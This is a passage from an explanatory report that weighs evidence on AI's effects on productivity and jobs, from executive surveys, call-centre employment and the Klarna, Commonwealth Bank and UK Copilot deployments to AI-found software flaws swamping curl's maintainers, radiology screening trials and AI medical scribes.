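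A longer backlog can still be useful, because a scientist who chooses the ten most promising ideas out of 20 will probably learn more than one who chooses ten out of 12. The survey doesn't measure this benefit, and its figures are the scientists' own estimates. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell or develop AI for research, carried out the survey with MIT's FutureTech research group.

### What executives see in their own firms

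Senior managers can see whether sales or staffing have changed, even if they don't know how long each task takes. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing survey panels, three run by central banks and the Australian one by Macquarie University. The US and British panels recruit executives by telephone to confirm who they are, and don't pay them. Their reports of sales and employment have tracked national figures closely over the past decade.

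| | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of AI on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect of AI on employment | About zero | −0.7% |
| Executives who see no effect on employment | Over 90% | 63% |

The averages are rough because executives chose from five categories. The researchers counted every effect of up to 5% as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm gained 0.3% may well have answered "no impact".

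Shallow use probably explains part of the result. Although 69% of the firms used some form of AI, the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. A firm counts as a user even if only one department drafts text with a chatbot.

Executives expect larger effects, but these forecasts are harder to trust than their reports on the past. They have been good at forecasting their own sales and staffing a year ahead, but predicting what a new technology will do over three years is harder. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. About two-thirds of the job reduction that British firms expect would come from hiring fewer people, so current employees might not notice it at first.

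### Call centres and young workers

Labour savings are easier to see in call centres. The workforce data company Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call-centre employment grew for more than a decade but is now 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

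AI could plausibly explain a decline of this size. If every call centre saved as much time per issue as the support staff that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, and the number of issues stayed the same, employment could fall by 12%. The effect could be smaller because customers may contact companies more often when help is quicker, and many call centres have not adopted such tools. But chatbots that answer customers without any staff could reduce employment much further. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, since companies also improve their websites and cut costs for other reasons.

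In the Philippines, a major centre of the industry, employment has so far grown instead. Contact-centre and business-process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association, as reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). That figure includes office work other than answering calls. The growth could reflect new demand of the kind Bessen found in textiles, or work that moved from richer countries. If the work moved, some of the labour that an American company appeared to save would now be done in Manila.

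The savings from AI can leave workers worse off. Revelio Labs finds that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the people who leave call centres for another job move into other customer-service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American records from the payroll company ADP. It finds no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but a relative employment gap of 19% for young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. An earlier version of the paper reported a gap of 16%.

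The Danish data cast some doubt on whether AI caused the decline. Early-career jobs also declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. This calculation would miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence on current effects as inconclusive.

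### Whether the gains are only late

Small effects today could be an early stage of large ones. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a new general-purpose technology at first makes productivity look lower than it is. Firms have to train staff, redesign processes and develop new products. Productivity statistics include the hours spent on this work as an input but mostly omit what it creates. Later the firms benefit from the investment, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity.

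Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day. In the first year, five of them reorganise the firm's work around AI, and output falls to 95 units. The next year they return to their usual jobs and everyone produces 10% more, so output is 110. Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by 16%, although the lasting improvement is 10%, because the reorganisation is an investment that isn't counted as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investment related to computer hardware and software would put US productivity in 2017 almost 16% above the official level.

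Some of the evidence on AI fits this explanation. Danish workers were spending time on integrating chatbots, and US finance chiefs report gains that don't yet appear in their accounts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 US finance chiefs near the end of 2025. The executives said AI had raised output per worker that year by about 2.1% at large firms and 1.7% at small ones. But the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%. The changes they expected in 2026 implied a gain of 1.8%, close to what they believed they had already achieved. Baslandze and colleagues see this as a sign of a delay between adopting AI and earning revenue from it.

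The gap has at least two other possible explanations. The executives may overestimate what AI has done, as individual users sometimes do. Or the gains may be real but go to customers, in which case the gap would not close with time. If every law firm can draft a contract in half the time, competition may force them all to charge less, and revenue per lawyer need not rise.

The Danish results are also some evidence against the J-curve. Employers that combined encouragement, their own chatbots and training had already made some of the investments it depends on, and their employees reported larger benefits. But pay and employment at these workplaces changed no more than elsewhere. Two years may be too short for effects to appear, and without revenue data the researchers couldn't measure productivity itself.

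National statistics are not yet a precise test of AI's effect on productivity. The 0.29% gain that executives reported over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US output per hour fell by more than 1% in 2022 and rose by more than 2% in 2024, so ordinary fluctuations can easily hide an effect that small. A strong year for productivity would not confirm the J-curve either, because the economic cycle and investment in data centres also affect the figures.

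Larger gains would be easier to detect. US executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over three years, or nearly 0.8 percentage points a year. If the J-curve is right, the firms that reorganised most should pull ahead of similar firms in revenue per employee over that period. If they don't, delayed gains become a less convincing explanation.

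## Deployments where the gain shrank or the work moved

Averages over thousands of firms don't show how a promised saving disappears. Individual deployments can, if someone recorded what happened after the announcement.

### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. According to Fortune (2024), the company expected its profit to improve by $40 million.

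The figure of 700 agents is the chatbot's workload converted into jobs, not a count of people who left. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That is about 3,300 per agent, or more than 150 per working day, so many of the chats must have been very short, or Klarna assumed that an agent handles several at once. The conversion also doesn't account for how well the chatbot solved customers' problems.

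In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Fortune (2025) concluded that chatbots were cheaper than people but not as good at some of the work. Until then, customers with difficult problems had presumably received worse service. The outsourced agents may also lose work. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* reports that Klarna planned to eventually replace them with remote workers who log in on demand. The company still expected its workforce to shrink as people left.

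Klarna kept using the chatbot after this change, which news reports treated as a reversal. By early 2026, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra, and human staff were handling important customers. Both this figure and the earlier one of 700 leave out the human agents' pay and any business lost through poor service, which Klarna would have to subtract to find the net saving.

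### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

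Both could be right. If calls would have grown by 3,000 a week without the bot, a bot that handles 2,000 of them still leaves staff with 1,000 more than before. But a bank can't use avoided calls to justify cutting staff if the total is going up.

The bank's own figure also looks too small to justify the job cuts. Two thousand calls a week spread over 45 jobs is about 44 calls per person, or nine a day. That isn't a full week's work unless the calls were very long or the staff had many other duties.

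In August, after the union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal, the bank dropped the plan and told Information Age it had been wrong to decide that the jobs were unnecessary. It let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving within the bank and leaving. The union said the employees had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills (quoted in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). The reversal does not show how many calls the bot saves.

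### Copilot in the British civil service

From September to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Dillon and colleagues tested in private firms. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* lists 12 participating organisations. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports that the headline saving of 26 minutes a day came from users' own estimates.

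One participant, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely at the minutes saved. For its *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then corrected these figures, counting the time spent as a loss if someone didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot.

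| Task | Hours saved, uncorrected | After removing unused output | After also removing extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| **Average of all 15 kinds of task in the comparison** | **1.05** | **0.88** | **0.46** |

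The averages in the last row weight each kind of task by how often people recorded it. The corrections remove more than half of the saving, mostly because of extra tasks. The second correction is probably too strict, because it treats every extra task as worthless. A meeting summary that nobody would have written by hand may still be useful to a colleague who missed the meeting.

Even so, the corrected result is close to the official 26 minutes. The corrected savings total about 600 hours across 300 diaries, which is two hours a week per diary, or 24 minutes per working day. Without the correction, the result would be about 56 minutes. The agreement between the corrected and official figures only weakly supports the official one, because both are users' own estimates. Only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and most of those had volunteered for the pilot.

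The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes, compared with 42 without Copilot, and wrote better summaries. In Excel, they took 25 minutes, compared with 21 without it, and made more mistakes, although the diaries showed that Copilot saved time on data analysis. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result.

The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. But the evaluation collected little data on productivity because measuring it wasn't a main aim. The published report also doesn't subtract the cost of licences or electricity. Some staff benefited in ways other than saving time. One with a hearing disability could relax in meetings without fear of missing something.

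*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), a later and larger study, is more favourable. It covered 3,549 staff and surveyed a comparison group. Users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than the comparison group did on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. But the department didn't allocate licences at random or survey anyone before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, so employees who were already happier may have been keener to get one.

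### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also reports flaws to open-source projects. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and finding a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer repairs it.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. The table compares the later stages with the May figures that Openwall (2026) quotes.

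| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still waiting for one tripled. Patches lag behind reports, so part of the backlog only reflects how recently Anthropic sent the reports.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixed flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that 4,866 more had been sent to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference between the 217 and the 629. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which a patch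 has appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reports just 15 new fixes between September and November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the number of patched flaws as 421 in September, so that number rose by 208. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is neutral.

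VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because the point of finding flaws early is to fix them before anyone attacks.

The work falls on whoever has to decide which reports matter. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. At first, outside firms checked Anthropic's findings before sending them to maintainers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described this human review as the bottleneck and offered projects a free scanner. Maintainers who sign up do the checking themselves. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check.

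### What happened to curl

The open-source project curl makes software that transfers data over networks and runs in billions of devices. The project used to pay people who found security flaws, a scheme known as a bug bounty. Then chatbots made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, includes one such report with an invented function and crash. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

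Invented reports became rare, but this may not be because the payments ended, since AI models were also improving. The workload still grew. In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four reports a week, each taking hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). During one week in October 2026 it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

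If each report takes three hours of the team's time, the earlier rate meant about 10 hours of work a week and the later one 210. The later figure is 30 hours a week for each of the seven people on the 2025 security team, not counting repairs. Better reports take longer to review, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to study a plausible report. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring real flaws because AI found them would betray curl's users.

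The curl project responded by accepting no security reports in July 2026 and postponing a release by two weeks to deal with the reports that would follow (Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*). Since 26 October it has also handled less serious flaws in public, where more people can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, so some of the burden passes to users.

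In November Anthropic's new scanner sent curl 45 supposed security flaws in a single email, 44 of them rated low (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Of the first 34 that curl published, the maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. They had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 they had assessed. Anthropic's reported rate of 94.2% is not directly comparable, because it covers findings that outside firms reviewed and includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix.

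AI has also helped curl a great deal. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools on curl's code for about a year and found 35 flaws that were then published, more than any other group or person has found. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg only praises the work. Aisle's staff checked the findings and contributed dozens of code changes, so the company did much of the work that other reporters leave to the maintainers.

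### Twice as many papers to review

Reviewers of scientific papers face a similar problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers. Each paper needs a video of an author explaining it, and submissions are public and name their authors. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

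With 2.08 times as many papers, reviewers would have to spend 52% less time on each to keep their total workload the same. AI may help them review faster, especially where a computer can check a proof. The submission count doesn't show how many of the additional papers are good. If many are, faster progress in the field requires the extra reviewing. The new rules move part of the work back to authors, who have to show that they understand what they submit.

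### Radiologists and breast screening

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Reading scans is only part of the job. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, it would save 18% of their working hours.

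Demand for radiologists grew, contrary to Hinton's prediction. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, according to Mousa. Hinton has since told the *New York Times* that the prediction was too broad and wrong about the timing, but right about the direction. Any hospital that believed the prediction and trained or hired too few radiologists would have had to pay higher salaries and make patients wait longer.

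The demand for radiologists looks like Bessen's pattern in textiles, where cheaper output raised employment. But patients are also getting older and doctors order more scans, so the figures don't show that AI created the demand. A shortage of radiologists can exist even if AI saves a lot of time on particular tasks.

Swedish breast screening provides the best example of such a saving. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the MASAI trial, software rated the risk of cancer in each image, and only high-risk images went to two readers, with one reading the rest. More than 105,000 women took part, and chance decided which method the clinics used for each of them. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the main results:

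- Radiologists made 44% fewer readings.
- They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group.
- False alarms rose only from 1.4% to 1.5% of women.

The saved readings also did not leave more cancers to appear later. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 show that in the two years after screening, doctors diagnosed 1.55 further cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

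MASAI measured the harm that a faster method was most likely to cause, and the saving remained after accounting for it. The 44% saving is in readings, not paid hours, and excludes the price of the software. Some of the extra cancers found may have been harmless and better left untreated. The trial used one AI system in one region, but few claims about labour savings have evidence this good.

### Whether AI notes raise medical bills

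AI scribes may also change what patients and insurers pay. In the United States, a more detailed note can justify a higher bill, and doctors with a scribe see slightly more patients.

Doctors seem to bill more when they use AI scribes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors who adopted a scribe billed for about 1.8 more units of work a week, worth around $3,000 a year at the rates of Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported 11% more units and 14% more recorded diagnoses of the kind that raise insurers' payments, according to *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (2025).

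How much of this is a cost depends on what the money paid for. An additional visit provides more care, but if a doctor lists two more illnesses for the same visit, the hospital's gain is a loss to insurers, and eventually to taxpayers and people who pay premiums. Some of those illnesses will be real ones that doctors used to leave out for lack of time, and recording them may improve later treatment.

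Neither result measures total health spending. Insurers may also respond by lowering payment rates or checking claims more strictly. An estimate that counts only the doctor's saved minutes leaves out these payments, whether they rise or fall.

### How a weak sample became a headline

Cases like these become public because someone wanted to tell them. Klarna announced its 700-agent figure while it was reportedly considering a stock-market listing, and the Australian union publicised a mistake that helped its campaign. A bank that replaced 45 people without trouble would hardly have made the news, nor would a chatbot project that a firm quietly dropped. Counting known reversals therefore doesn't reveal how often deployments disappoint. Most cases also lack a control group. They are more useful for identifying costs that an estimate missed.

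Surveys can have the same weakness while looking more precise. In August 2025 news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects.

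A reported 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% without a successful deployment therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did run one, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%. For general chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, so the failure rate among those that ran a pilot was 20%.

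Success meant that users or managers had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee half an hour a week might not have qualified, and a pilot still under way could not have qualified yet.

The sample is also too small for a precise figure. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even in a random sample of that size, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. These organisations weren't a random sample, and people who agree to talk about AI at a conference may have had unusually good or bad experiences with it.
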